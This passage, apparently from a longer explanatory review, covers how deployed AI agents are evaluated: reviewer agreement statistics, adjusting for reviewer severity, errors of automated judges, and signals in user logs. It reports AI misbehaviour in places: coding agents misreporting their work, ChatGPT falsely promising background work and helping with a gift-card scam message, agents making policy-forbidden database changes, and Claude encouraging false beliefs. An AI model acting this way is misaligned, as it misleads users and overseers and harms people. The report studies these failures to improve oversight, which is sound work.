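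None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as those in education and asylum, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by then. Most of the standards are still being drafted, and Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias.

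## Repeated ratings of live agents

In the controlled experiments, people judged an agent's work once. A company running a live agent usually has reviewers score a new sample every week or two and tracks the average score. If the average changes, the cause may be a change in the agent, the reviewers, their standards or the users.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Teams often check their reviewers by giving two of them the same traces and counting how often they agree. The raw percentage is flattering when most traces are good. Suppose two reviewers each pass 90% of traces and agree on 90%. If each had passed traces at random at that rate, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both would fail 1%, so they would agree on 82% by luck. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

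κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. In this example of 100 traces, both reviewers passed 85, both failed 5, and they split on 10. Of the 15 traces that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only 5. If the point of reviewing is to find failures, the kappa of 0.44 describes their agreement better than the raw agreement rate of 90%.

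Kappa can also stay low when reviewers agree more often. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people labelled 120 customer-service conversations for compliance with company policy. After they met to clarify the criterion and labelled the conversations again, raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa fell from 0.32 to 0.31. Both people had passed more conversations the second time, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Gwet's AC1, another agreement statistic, rose from 0.32 to 0.60. It estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average pass rate, so a high pass rate lowers the estimate. On the 100 invented traces above, AC1 would be 0.88, twice the kappa. Publishing the counts is safest because readers can calculate either statistic from them.

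Neither statistic shows which reviewer is stricter. A team needs to know this whenever the mix of reviewers changes between batches.

### Separating the reviewer from the agent

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied a voice-and-video agent that conducts job interviews. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of live interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches. Their rubric had nine areas, including conversation structure, latency (how long the agent takes to respond) and whether the sound matched the picture. Each area's score is the share of its checklist items that the interview passed, and the index is the average of the nine scores. Reviewers also flagged critical failures and gave an overall impression from 1 to 10.

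The researchers model each score as a sum:

score = agent's reliability in that batch + reviewer's severity + noise

A stricter reviewer has a lower severity term, and the noise covers anything specific to one interview. Suppose Ana scores all of April's interviews and averages 0.5, and Ben scores all of May's and averages 0. The agent may have got worse by 0.5, Ben may be stricter by 0.5, or the drop may be a mix of the two. Scoring more interviews in the same pattern can't separate these explanations. If Ana and Ben each score part of May's batch, they are judging the same agent, so the gap between their May averages estimates the difference in severity. Any change left after removing that gap is attributed to the agent.

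The team can compare two reviewers who have no batch in common through a third who shares a batch with each. If Ana and Ben share one batch, and Ben and Carla share another, the team can use Ben's ratings to compare Ana with Carla. This method assumes that all reviewers receive equally difficult interviews and that each reviewer's severity stays constant. It shows how the agent's performance changed on one reviewer's scale, but not which reviewer's scale is right.

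In the study, reviewer A scored every batch, reviewer B joined in May, and reviewer C scored only 47 live recordings. On the same batches, B's index scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. (The standard deviation measures how widely the scores of individual recordings spread.) The batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

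A gap of this size can hide a real improvement. If B scores half of a batch that A used to score alone, the raw average falls by 0.5 × 0.79, or about 0.4, even if the agent hasn't changed. At the firm, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings (43%) in the batch of 10 August, which lowered that batch's average by 0.34. The agent's adjusted score had risen by 0.48 since 9 May, before B started, but the raw average had risen by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the raw trend was almost flat at 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the adjusted trend was 0.102.

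The most convincing check on the adjustment uses only Reviewer A's scores, which need no correction for a changing roster. They rose by 0.124 a month. This check would still be wrong if A had become more lenient over the five months, but B would have had to become more lenient too, because the gap between their scores showed no trend. A team could test for this by mixing old recordings into new batches and comparing the new scores with the originals. Zhang and Esposito instead assume that standards held steady, which they consider plausible because the rubric did not change and the firm did not replace its reviewers.

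One severity figure per reviewer is also too simple, because the gap between A and B varied by criterion and by batch. B scored latency 1.40 standard deviations lower than A but conversation structure only 0.13 lower. They agreed closely on whether the video froze, which leaves less room for judgment than whether a pause is too long. B was more lenient than A on critical failures, flagging them 2.2 percentage points less often in the same batches. Across the nine batches they shared, the gap on the index ranged from 0.53 to 0.90. A single average correction is therefore good enough to track changes over months but too rough to judge any one batch.

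### What changed in the interviewing agent

After adjusting for reviewers, the researchers smoothed the results so that each batch's estimate also draws on neighbouring batches, with more weight given to precise batches. The index rose by 0.53 standard deviations between 29 March and 10 August. Critical failures started at 2.8% of interviews, peaked at 6.3% around 9 May and fell to 2.5% by 10 August.

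The firm's summary showed a critical-failure rate of 0% in the last batch, which contained 35 recordings. If 2.5% of interviews still had critical failures, a sample of 35 would include no failures about 41% of the time.

Around a new release on 12 April, the index rose by 0.20 standard deviations even though critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. Because the index also hid this trade-off, Zhang and Esposito recommend reporting each area separately. The share of interviews that lost marks for conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%. This was the only improvement that remained statistically significant after the strictest correction for testing nine areas at once. Four areas showed no trend, in some cases because almost every interview already had full marks.

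Some of the critical failures may not have been the agent's fault. About 73% of them involved mismatched audio and video. In August, engineers discovered that when a candidate reconnected during an interview, a second recording could overwrite the first. A reviewer watching the damaged file might well have blamed the agent. The mix of jobs and candidates also changed. Software jobs grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and referrals fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August. The recordings included no information about the job or the candidate, so the researchers couldn't adjust for either change.

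The firm's reviewers also scored a test version of the agent in the same way, and their overall impressions were most useful there. Its average impression score fell from 8.5 in the spring to 3.9 in early summer, while the nine checklist scores barely changed, so the checklist alone would not have revealed the problem. One reviewer scored nearly all of these recordings and evidently noticed something the rubric left out. The engineers were testing ways to reconnect dropped calls at the time. The problem never reached live interviews, but no record shows whether the reviewer's scores were the reason.

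### How long an evaluation stays useful

An evaluation describes the agent on the day of the interviews. Zhang and Esposito treat reliability as something that wanders unpredictably afterwards. If its movement over one week has variance *q*, then:

variance after *h* weeks = variance at the last batch + *qh*

The researchers estimated *q* from the periods between releases, since a team knows when it releases a new version and can evaluate it then. The typical weekly movement was 0.086 standard deviations, so *q* is 0.086², or about 0.0074. The uncertainty was about 0.05 straight after the last batch. Five weeks later it would be √(0.05² + 5 × 0.0074), or about 0.20, which is as large as the biggest change the researchers measured, around the April release. After about five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether a change of that size had occurred.

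The five-week estimate is loose, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks, and it suggests a steadier decay than the data show. Most of the movement between releases came in one jump in late May, about seven weeks after the April release. Nothing in the change log explains it. Someone may have changed a setting without logging it, the supplier may have updated the model under the same name, or the mix of candidates may have shifted. Without that jump, the data are consistent with no change in the agent's index between releases. Another jump could come the day after an evaluation, so the five-week estimate is not a guarantee.

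The best interval also depends on money. The researchers assume that the loss from acting on a wrong estimate grows with the square of the error. Let *c* be the cost of a batch and *L* the weekly loss per unit of squared error. Evaluating every *h* weeks costs *c*/*h* a week, and drift between evaluations adds an average loss of *Lqh*/2 a week. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal:

*h* = √(2*c* / *Lq*)

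Suppose a batch costs $4,000 and misjudging the agent by 0.2 standard deviations costs $2,000 a week. *L* is then 2,000/0.2² = 50,000, and the best interval is √(8,000/370), or about 4.6 weeks. If the agent's weekly variance were four times as large, the interval would halve. This version of the formula ignores sampling error, so it suits large batches. The researchers didn't know the firm's cost per batch or its loss from errors, and they don't say whether its fortnightly schedule was right.

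### Evaluation and the capacity to repair

The paper also proves that evaluation has no value if it cannot affect repairs. In the model, the firm's losses depend only on the agent's reliability and the repairs the firm makes. If the firm can't make repairs, or would make the same ones whatever reviewers found, reviewing changes neither the agent's reliability nor the losses and only adds expense. For the result to hold in practice, "repair" has to include switching the agent off or limiting what it may do, because a bad score that prompts either decision is clearly worth having.

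Evaluation can also be less valuable when a firm has plenty of repair capacity. Suppose a firm suspects two faults, and exactly one of them, equally likely to be either, is costing it $10,000. Each repair costs $1,000. If the engineers have time for only one repair, guessing gains $4,000 on average, while an evaluation that identifies the real fault raises the gain to $9,000, so the evaluation is worth $5,000. If they have time for both repairs, they can gain $8,000 without an evaluation, so it is worth only the $1,000 saved by skipping the unnecessary repair.

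The interviewing firm received findings every two weeks but released only three new versions in five months. This suggests that there were fewer fixes than findings, though the record would look the same if the firm had deliberately bundled its fixes.

Support tickets provide evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers. From May to mid-September, the ratio of tickets about interviews to tickets about technical issues, which the same users filed on the same system, fell by about 10% a month. The number of interview tickets stayed roughly level while the number of interviews about doubled. Only some candidates complain when something goes wrong, and two steady trends can match by coincidence, so the tickets support the adjusted scores but don't confirm them. The firm began recording tickets consistently only in May, too late to check the spring rise in critical failures.

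None of this shows that evaluation caused the improvement, because the firm had no unevaluated version of the agent for comparison. Zhang and Esposito ask how much of the improvement the reviewing programme would need to have caused to cover its cost. Reviewers' pay came to $7,806 a month. In September the firm received 428 fewer interview tickets than it would have at May's ratio of interview to technical tickets. If each ticket costs $100 to handle, the programme breaks even if it caused 18% of that reduction. This calculation leaves out the engineers' time, and the average reduction over the summer was much smaller than September's.

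The study covers one agent at one firm, and two people did almost all the scoring of live interviews. The researchers also have a professional interest in human evaluation. Ansari is the founder and chief executive of the AI company micro1, and Esposito is its chief economist. In *No Last Mile* (2026), Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, including Zhang, argue that AI will keep needing structured human evaluation even as models improve. Their interest is a bigger concern for the cost estimate, which depends on the baseline and ticket price they chose, than for the gap between reviewers.

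### Users who leave without a word

Ren and Ahn use a similar model of biased raters for their business-analysis agent, SharpInsight, but add that some outcomes are never seen. Users may leave after an agent fails them, so a team can't count silence as success. In their sample of 107 sessions, which included extra hard ones, 14 went smoothly, 34 involved a struggle and 13 ended with the user blocked. The other 46 were unknown, because the user sent one request and showed no sign of trouble. The share of smooth sessions could therefore be anywhere from 13%, if none of the unknown sessions went well, to 56%, if all of them did. Leaving out the unknown sessions gives 23%, which is right only if they went smoothly as often as the rest.

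They also began asking automated judges for small, checkable facts, such as whether the user had repeated a request, instead of a verdict on the session. They then applied fixed rules to the answers to produce the verdict. Two models' verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.81 under this method, compared with 0.63 when each model labelled the outcome directly. A fact counts only if the two models reach a kappa of 0.60 on it. "Overclaiming" failed this test at 0.21, with one model finding 53 cases and the other 15.

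Judges can agree with each other even when the material they were all given is flawed. To save money, the team at first showed judges only the beginning and end of long answers, which for the agent's longest reports was typically about 6% of the text. When the team checked 20 of these reports in full, the reports' average checklist score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the share without contradictions fell from 90% to 5%.

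Ren and Ahn also measured how much scores vary when nothing has changed. They randomly split the agent's users into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven measures. An ordinary test that treated each exchange as independent gave at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users can shift an average. Grouping the data by user and recalibrating the thresholds cut this to 4.5%. But the stricter test is much less sensitive. The agent's failure rate would have to nearly double, from 3.6% to 6.8%, for the test to detect the change 80% of the time. Any team with enough logged sessions can run the same exercise before deciding that this month's score differs from last month's.

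Both judges were Claude models from Anthropic, and the team had no human labels to compare them with. The kappas therefore measure how much the models agreed with each other, and both models could be wrong.

### Where automated judges' errors lean

Im compared automated judges with people. The study used 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail requests under a written policy. The benchmark checks the final database against a correct answer. Live services rarely have a correct answer to check against, so they often use an automated judge. When GPT-4.1 mini judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time.

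To check the automated verdicts, two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing those verdicts, then met to settle their disagreements. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 conversations. By the human labels, the agent handled about 57% of requests correctly. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%, so it would have reported a success rate of about 95%. It passed roughly 92% of the conversations that the human labellers had marked as failures.

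In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent changed the database when policy required it to refuse, for example by cancelling a reservation that wasn't eligible for cancellation. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy document. A rule that compared whether the request should have led to a database change with whether one happened caught all 11. This rule needs no language model, but someone has to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change. Because it can't check the change itself, it missed 25 cases in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

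The results with complete transcripts show how much the choice of judge matters:

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The weaker model was far too lenient, and the policy document made little difference to its judgments. The same document caused the stronger model to reject most of the good work. A team that upgraded its judge and added the policy at the same time could see its agent's score drop sharply even though the agent hadn't changed.

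Compliance with policy was hard for both people and automated methods to judge. No automated method matched the human labels more often than labelling every conversation "compliant", which would have matched 69% of the time. The two human raters, Im and a colleague at the same company, also agreed with each other least on this question. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 models, which are now old, so the error rates probably won't hold for current agents, though the method of measuring them will still apply.

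### Correcting a judge's scores

A team that knows its judge's error rates can allow for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a calibration set, which is a collection of outputs labelled by both people and the judge, to estimate how often the judge passes good work and how often it passes bad work. The corrected success rate is:

(judge's overall pass rate − its pass rate on bad work) / (its pass rate on good work − its pass rate on bad work)

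Suppose a judge passes 95% of good traces, 40% of bad ones and 84% of this month's traces. The corrected success rate is (0.84 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 80%.

This correction works only if the judge can distinguish good work from bad. In Im's study, GPT-4.1 mini passed about 97% of the good conversations and 92% of the bad ones. The difference between these rates, about 0.045 before rounding, is the denominator of the correction, so a one-point change in the judge's pass rate would move the corrected estimate by more than 20 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy, the same change would move it by about two points.

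*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected scores can be unstable when the calibration set is small. If the labelled examples in that set differ from the work being judged, the correction can also introduce a bias that the paper's own diagnostics would not detect. Drift makes such a mismatch likely, because the kinds of mistakes the agent makes can change after the examples are labelled.

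Judges change as well. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so they looked about equally good. But correlation ignores severity, and the models' average scores for the same essays differed by as much as 219 points. Severity shifted in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. Asking a model to score an essay several times made the result more stable but did not make it accurate.

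These results come from essays rather than agent traces, but the remedy is the same as for human reviewers, which is to have the judges score some of the same work. When both versions of a judge scored the same 20 essays, a standard statistical test had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five shifts. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Using 100 human-scored essays to correct each judge's average severity reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the models and the people disagreed about which essays were better, which adjusting for severity cannot fix.

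A team could keep a set of human-labelled traces for the same purpose and have both the old and new judges score them before switching. The team would need to keep adding recent traces, because the old ones can't test how a judge handles the agent's new faults.

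## Users' reactions in usage records

Users are present for every session, whereas reviewers score only a sample. The logs record when users rephrase a request, stop the agent midway, delete its edits or close the window. Users rarely intend these actions as evaluations of the agent, so the developer has to work out what each one meant.

### Two readings of each reaction

| What the record shows | Damning reading | Innocent reading |
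|---|---|---|
| A complaint | The agent did something wrong | The agent rightly refused, or applied a rule the user dislikes |
| A rephrased request | The agent misunderstood | The user was vague the first time |
| An interruption | The agent was going the wrong way | The user had enough help to carry on alone |
| An undone edit | The edit was bad | The user was trying out an idea |
| An abandoned session | The user gave up | The user got what they came for |
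| A driver taking over from a self-driving car | The car was about to make a mistake | The driver was being cautious or wanted another route |

Programmers often correct their agents, even when the work goes well. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Yet a language model rated 87.5% of all the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, and human ratings of 100 sessions gave almost the same share. Counting every correction as a failure would therefore misclassify many sessions that ended well. The success ratings may be too high, though, because the logs could be missing sessions that users abandoned. If such sessions made up 10% of the true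 total and scored zero, the average rating would fall from 73 to 66.

Keeping an agent's work is as ambiguous as undoing it. About 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in users' saved changes, and users chose not to keep most of the rest. The share kept was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the saved code, and 56% where the user and agent both wrote some. Either the agent did better work when left alone or its users checked less. A security scan found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, and 0.15 when the work was shared. This is weak evidence that users checked less, because the projects may have differed in other ways.

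Users' words are not a reliable guide to their satisfaction either. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell from users' messages which writers had reported being dissatisfied. In the English conversations, 17.8% of the labels were "dissatisfied", so flagging at random would be right 17.8% of the time. The best models scored up to 15 points higher, or about 33%, when this accuracy was averaged over strict and loose cutoffs. At that rate, there are about two false alarms for every correct flag. Comparing a message with the same user's previous one may help, presumably because some people are always curt.

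Many users also stay polite when they have good reason to complain. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines cases in which agents misreported their own work. Users sounded dissatisfied in 40% of 849 messages, compared with 18% in a comparison set of the same size. By subtraction, users first challenged the agent in 188 of the 849 messages, and they sounded dissatisfied in only 139 of those. A search for dissatisfied users would therefore have missed about a quarter of the first challenges. It would also miss useful detail in the messages it found, such as one user's report that a supposedly fixed build was "still failing" in automated tests.

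*TRACE* (2026) describes a tool that combines several of these signals. The tool gives a weight of 1 to a thumbs-down, a tool failure or an abrupt exit. Hints in the conversation, such as a repeated question or a frustrated tone, get 0.8 or 0.5 depending on how reliable they are. The tool multiplies each weight by its confidence that the signal is present and keeps only the highest result. It sends the session for diagnosis if that result is at least 0.7, or if any signal with a weight of 1 is present.

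A hint with a weight of 0.5 can't reach the 0.7 threshold, and because the tool doesn't add hints together, neither can ten of them. The refund customer asked for her money three times. If repetition has a weight of 0.8, the tool would send her session only if it was at least 87.5% confident that she was repeating herself. Yet it would send the session of any customer who left abruptly, including one who had just got her refund. Ren and Ahn's rule of recording silent departures as unknown is safer.

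### Searching where the user's mood worsens

OpenAI uses a worsening mood to decide which conversations to examine, and does not treat users' mood as something to maximise. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes the method:

1. An automated judge reads past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, and picks out those in which the user's mood gets worse.
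2. The judge works out whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused the change, and quotes the evidence.
3. It rates each problem from 0 (nothing wrong) to 7 (most serious).
4. Language models group the diagnoses to show which problems recur.

In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to clear some cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and replied, surprised and annoyed, that all the data had gone. A reviewer who saw only the request and the code might have approved the answer, because only the user's reply showed that ChatGPT had guessed wrong.

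In another case, ChatGPT kept promising to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not work that way. The user waited for hours and asked it to hurry, and ChatGPT eventually admitted it couldn't do the work. The judge recognised that the promises were false because ChatGPT had contradicted itself.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. Searching these conversations is therefore about twice as efficient as reading at random, but it may still leave most violations unread. If the mood worsened in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 4% of those contained a violation compared with 2% of the rest, the search would cover 200 violations and miss 1,900. OpenAI gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, so the true proportion missed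 could be quite different.

As a check, OpenAI compared the groups of problems found for different models. Without being told which faults to expect, the judges found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o but less prone to untrue statements, which matched public feedback and OpenAI's release notes.

OpenAI also tested the judges on conversations labelled by human experts, some from real traffic and some from testers trying to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 did better than o1, at finding real problems without false alarms and at matching the experts' severity ratings. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, had not been good enough for this work, and expects newer models to keep improving.

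The test set contained a higher share of problems than real traffic does, so a smaller share of a judge's flags will be correct in use. Suppose a judge catches 80% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If half the test conversations are bad, 94% of its flags are correct, but if 1% of live conversations are bad, only 14% of its flags are correct. People would have to check the flags, or at least a sample of them, before anyone acted on the results.

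The method's biggest weakness is that it depends on someone in the conversation sounding unhappy. The judges found faults that users seemed not to notice, but only in conversations where the mood had worsened anyway. In one of them, ChatGPT polished a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search found it because the user's pleas for money sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". If the user had sounded cheerful, ChatGPT would have given the same help and the search would have missed it, and the victim wasn't in the conversation to object.

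### Satisfied users of harmful conversations

People can also be pleased with conversations that harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) counted three kinds of conversation with Anthropic's Claude that could weaken users' judgement or independence. In the first, Claude may leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by agreeing that the government is spying on them. In the second, the user hands over moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person. In the third, the user hands over decisions that depend on their own values, such as what to write in a breakup message.

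Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They rated the potential for false beliefs as severe in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Including moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software.

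These figures measure how a conversation could affect the user. Signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that the user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may never come back to say so.

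The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of harm. This was true in every subject area, so it wasn't just that people who discuss relationships give kinder ratings. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users who have been misled can't mark a conversation down for it until they find out. The share was well below average where users had acted or judged against their own values, and many of those users said they regretted it.

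This is good evidence that users can approve of answers that don't benefit them, but weaker evidence that they prefer the harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't know how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

A further test suggests that training need not reproduce users' ratings. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw harmful answers of these kinds, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among them. Harmful answers were about as common among its choices as among unselected answers, so the reward model neither corrected the problem nor made it much worse.

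### Noise in conversational feedback

Estimates of how much feedback ordinary conversation contains vary, partly because studies define feedback differently. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The model labelled 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neither. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand, some from WildChat and some from LMSYS, a collection in which people were mostly comparing models. They found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages.

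The two teams could give the same message opposite labels. Liu and colleagues count a request for something the answer left out, such as a label on a chart's axis, as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues score a relevant follow-up question as positive because they treat it as a sign of engagement. Both approaches make sense, since a person may ask for more because an answer was incomplete or because it was interesting.

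The hand-labelling was fairly consistent, with a kappa of 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback at all. Automatic labelling was much worse. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models would probably do better, but many of the larger studies use automatic labels like these.

Users rarely praise models, and they sometimes praise bad responses. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read some of them and found users praising models for going along with requests that the models should have refused. A developer who rewarded whatever users praised would reward some of these responses too.

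Complaints can be misleading because users object to correct refusals. Peng and colleagues fixed 572 labels that came from such complaints, about 0.3% of a training set of about 186,000. When the choice was between refusing a dangerous request and answering it, a reward model trained with the fixes preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without them. But the fixes also made the model more cautious about harmless requests, where it preferred the helpful answer 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

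Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints could teach a model anything. For each method they took 20,000 conversations and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, sometimes showing it the user's complaint and sometimes only the original request. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate those answers. For comparison, they also used requests picked at random, and a method that simply encourages answers users praised and discourages those they complained about. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations, and on 500 harder requests from WildBench. Higher scores are better on both. With conversations from WildChat, the results were:

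| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Encourage praised answers, discourage others | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that took the complaint into account | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

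Most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model. On WildBench, training on requests that drew complaints worked no better than training on random ones, and taking the complaint into account made results noticeably worse. Using the complaints did help on MT-Bench in this experiment, but when Liu and colleagues repeated the test with LMSYS conversations, Mistral gained nothing from them on MT-Bench either. They suggest that WildBench requests are already clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely, but they didn't test this explanation.

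Peng and colleagues are more optimistic, and their results show that careful filtering can recover a useful signal. They dropped the messages whose meaning was unclear and trained a reward model on the rest. On the hardest level of a benchmark that tests whether style and length distort a reward model's scores, it scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On another benchmark it scored 86.0%, and the best conventional one scored 95.1%. It also learned more from the same amount of data when the data came from ten times as many users, which is an advantage of live feedback over a small team of paid raters. Both studies used chat, where a complaint usually concerns the last answer, but in a long agent session it could concern any of dozens of earlier actions.

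### How supervision of coding agents changes with experience

Reactions also change as users get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between one user message and the next.)

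Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it work, watch, and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this interpretation. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% of them the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction. Users may not lose much protection by giving up manual approval, since most testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt trial approved a dangerous command.

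The unfavorable interpretation is that users interrupt more because they have stopped checking and notice trouble only once it is under way. Mitchell and colleagues describe developers who become distant from the code they are supposed to review and then struggle to fix even simple problems in it. A user who has let the agent run for half an hour may see that something is wrong without knowing where it started.

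A rising interruption rate could mean that supervision is getting better or worse, because nobody knows how many turns needed interrupting. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 8% of new users' turns and 20% of experienced users' turns, because experienced users set harder tasks. Even if every interruption was justified, interruption rates of 5% for new users and 9% for experienced users would mean that new users stopped 63% of bad turns and experienced users 45%, so supervision would have got worse as the interruption rate rose. Many interruptions also aren't about mistakes. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14% the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

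Anthropic raises some of these doubts itself. Experienced users may take on harder work, and Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the change may only reflect users eventually changing that setting. There is also a selection effect, because users who disliked or distrusted the agent had probably left long before their 750th session.

The number of interventions means little without a measure of results. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop looks like a good sign, but Anthropic also takes more interruptions by experienced customers as a good sign. The staff figures are more convincing because they include a success rate, although Claude itself judged success.

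The public logs that Baumann and colleagues collected provide a partial outside check on Anthropic's findings. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns, and the rate was stable over the months studied. The researchers don't separate new users from experienced ones, so the stable rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's trend. They found that the agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted, whereas Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude asked more often than users interrupted. If agents seldom ask, users have to spot more of the problems themselves.

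### Users who test systems unasked

Some users investigate as well as react. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase to describe ordinary users noticing harmful behaviour in a system they use and trying to understand it. Their best-known case began when a researcher, Madland, posted a picture from a video call with a Black colleague. Twitter's software automatically cropped it to show only Madland, who is white. Madland posted that result too, and other users posted their own test pictures, some supporting the suspicion of racial bias and some countering it. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

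From this and three similar cases, Shen and colleagues describe four stages. Somebody notices a problem, others hear about it, people propose explanations and test them, and ideally the company fixes it, though some of these efforts stop before that last stage. Usage logs lack the third stage. A log contains whatever users happened to do, but a user who suspects bias can change one detail of a picture and see whether the result changes.

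Formal audits miss some problems because the auditors lack the background to recognise them. One team spent months removing racial and gender bias from software that writes captions for images. After release, users pointed out that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches. Audits also miss problems that arise when people use a system in ways nobody planned for. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) likewise describes users quickly finding serious faults that experts had overlooked. These cases became known because users succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate how many faults users missed or how often users were wrong.

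Agents are harder for the public to test than the cropping software was. Anyone could post a picture to Twitter, and everyone could see the result. The refund customer's conversation was private, another customer might get a different reply to the same words, and repeating the test would take another order and return. She could not have known that the same thing had happened to hundreds of other people. To her it may have looked like bad luck or company policy, and people seldom report either as a software fault.

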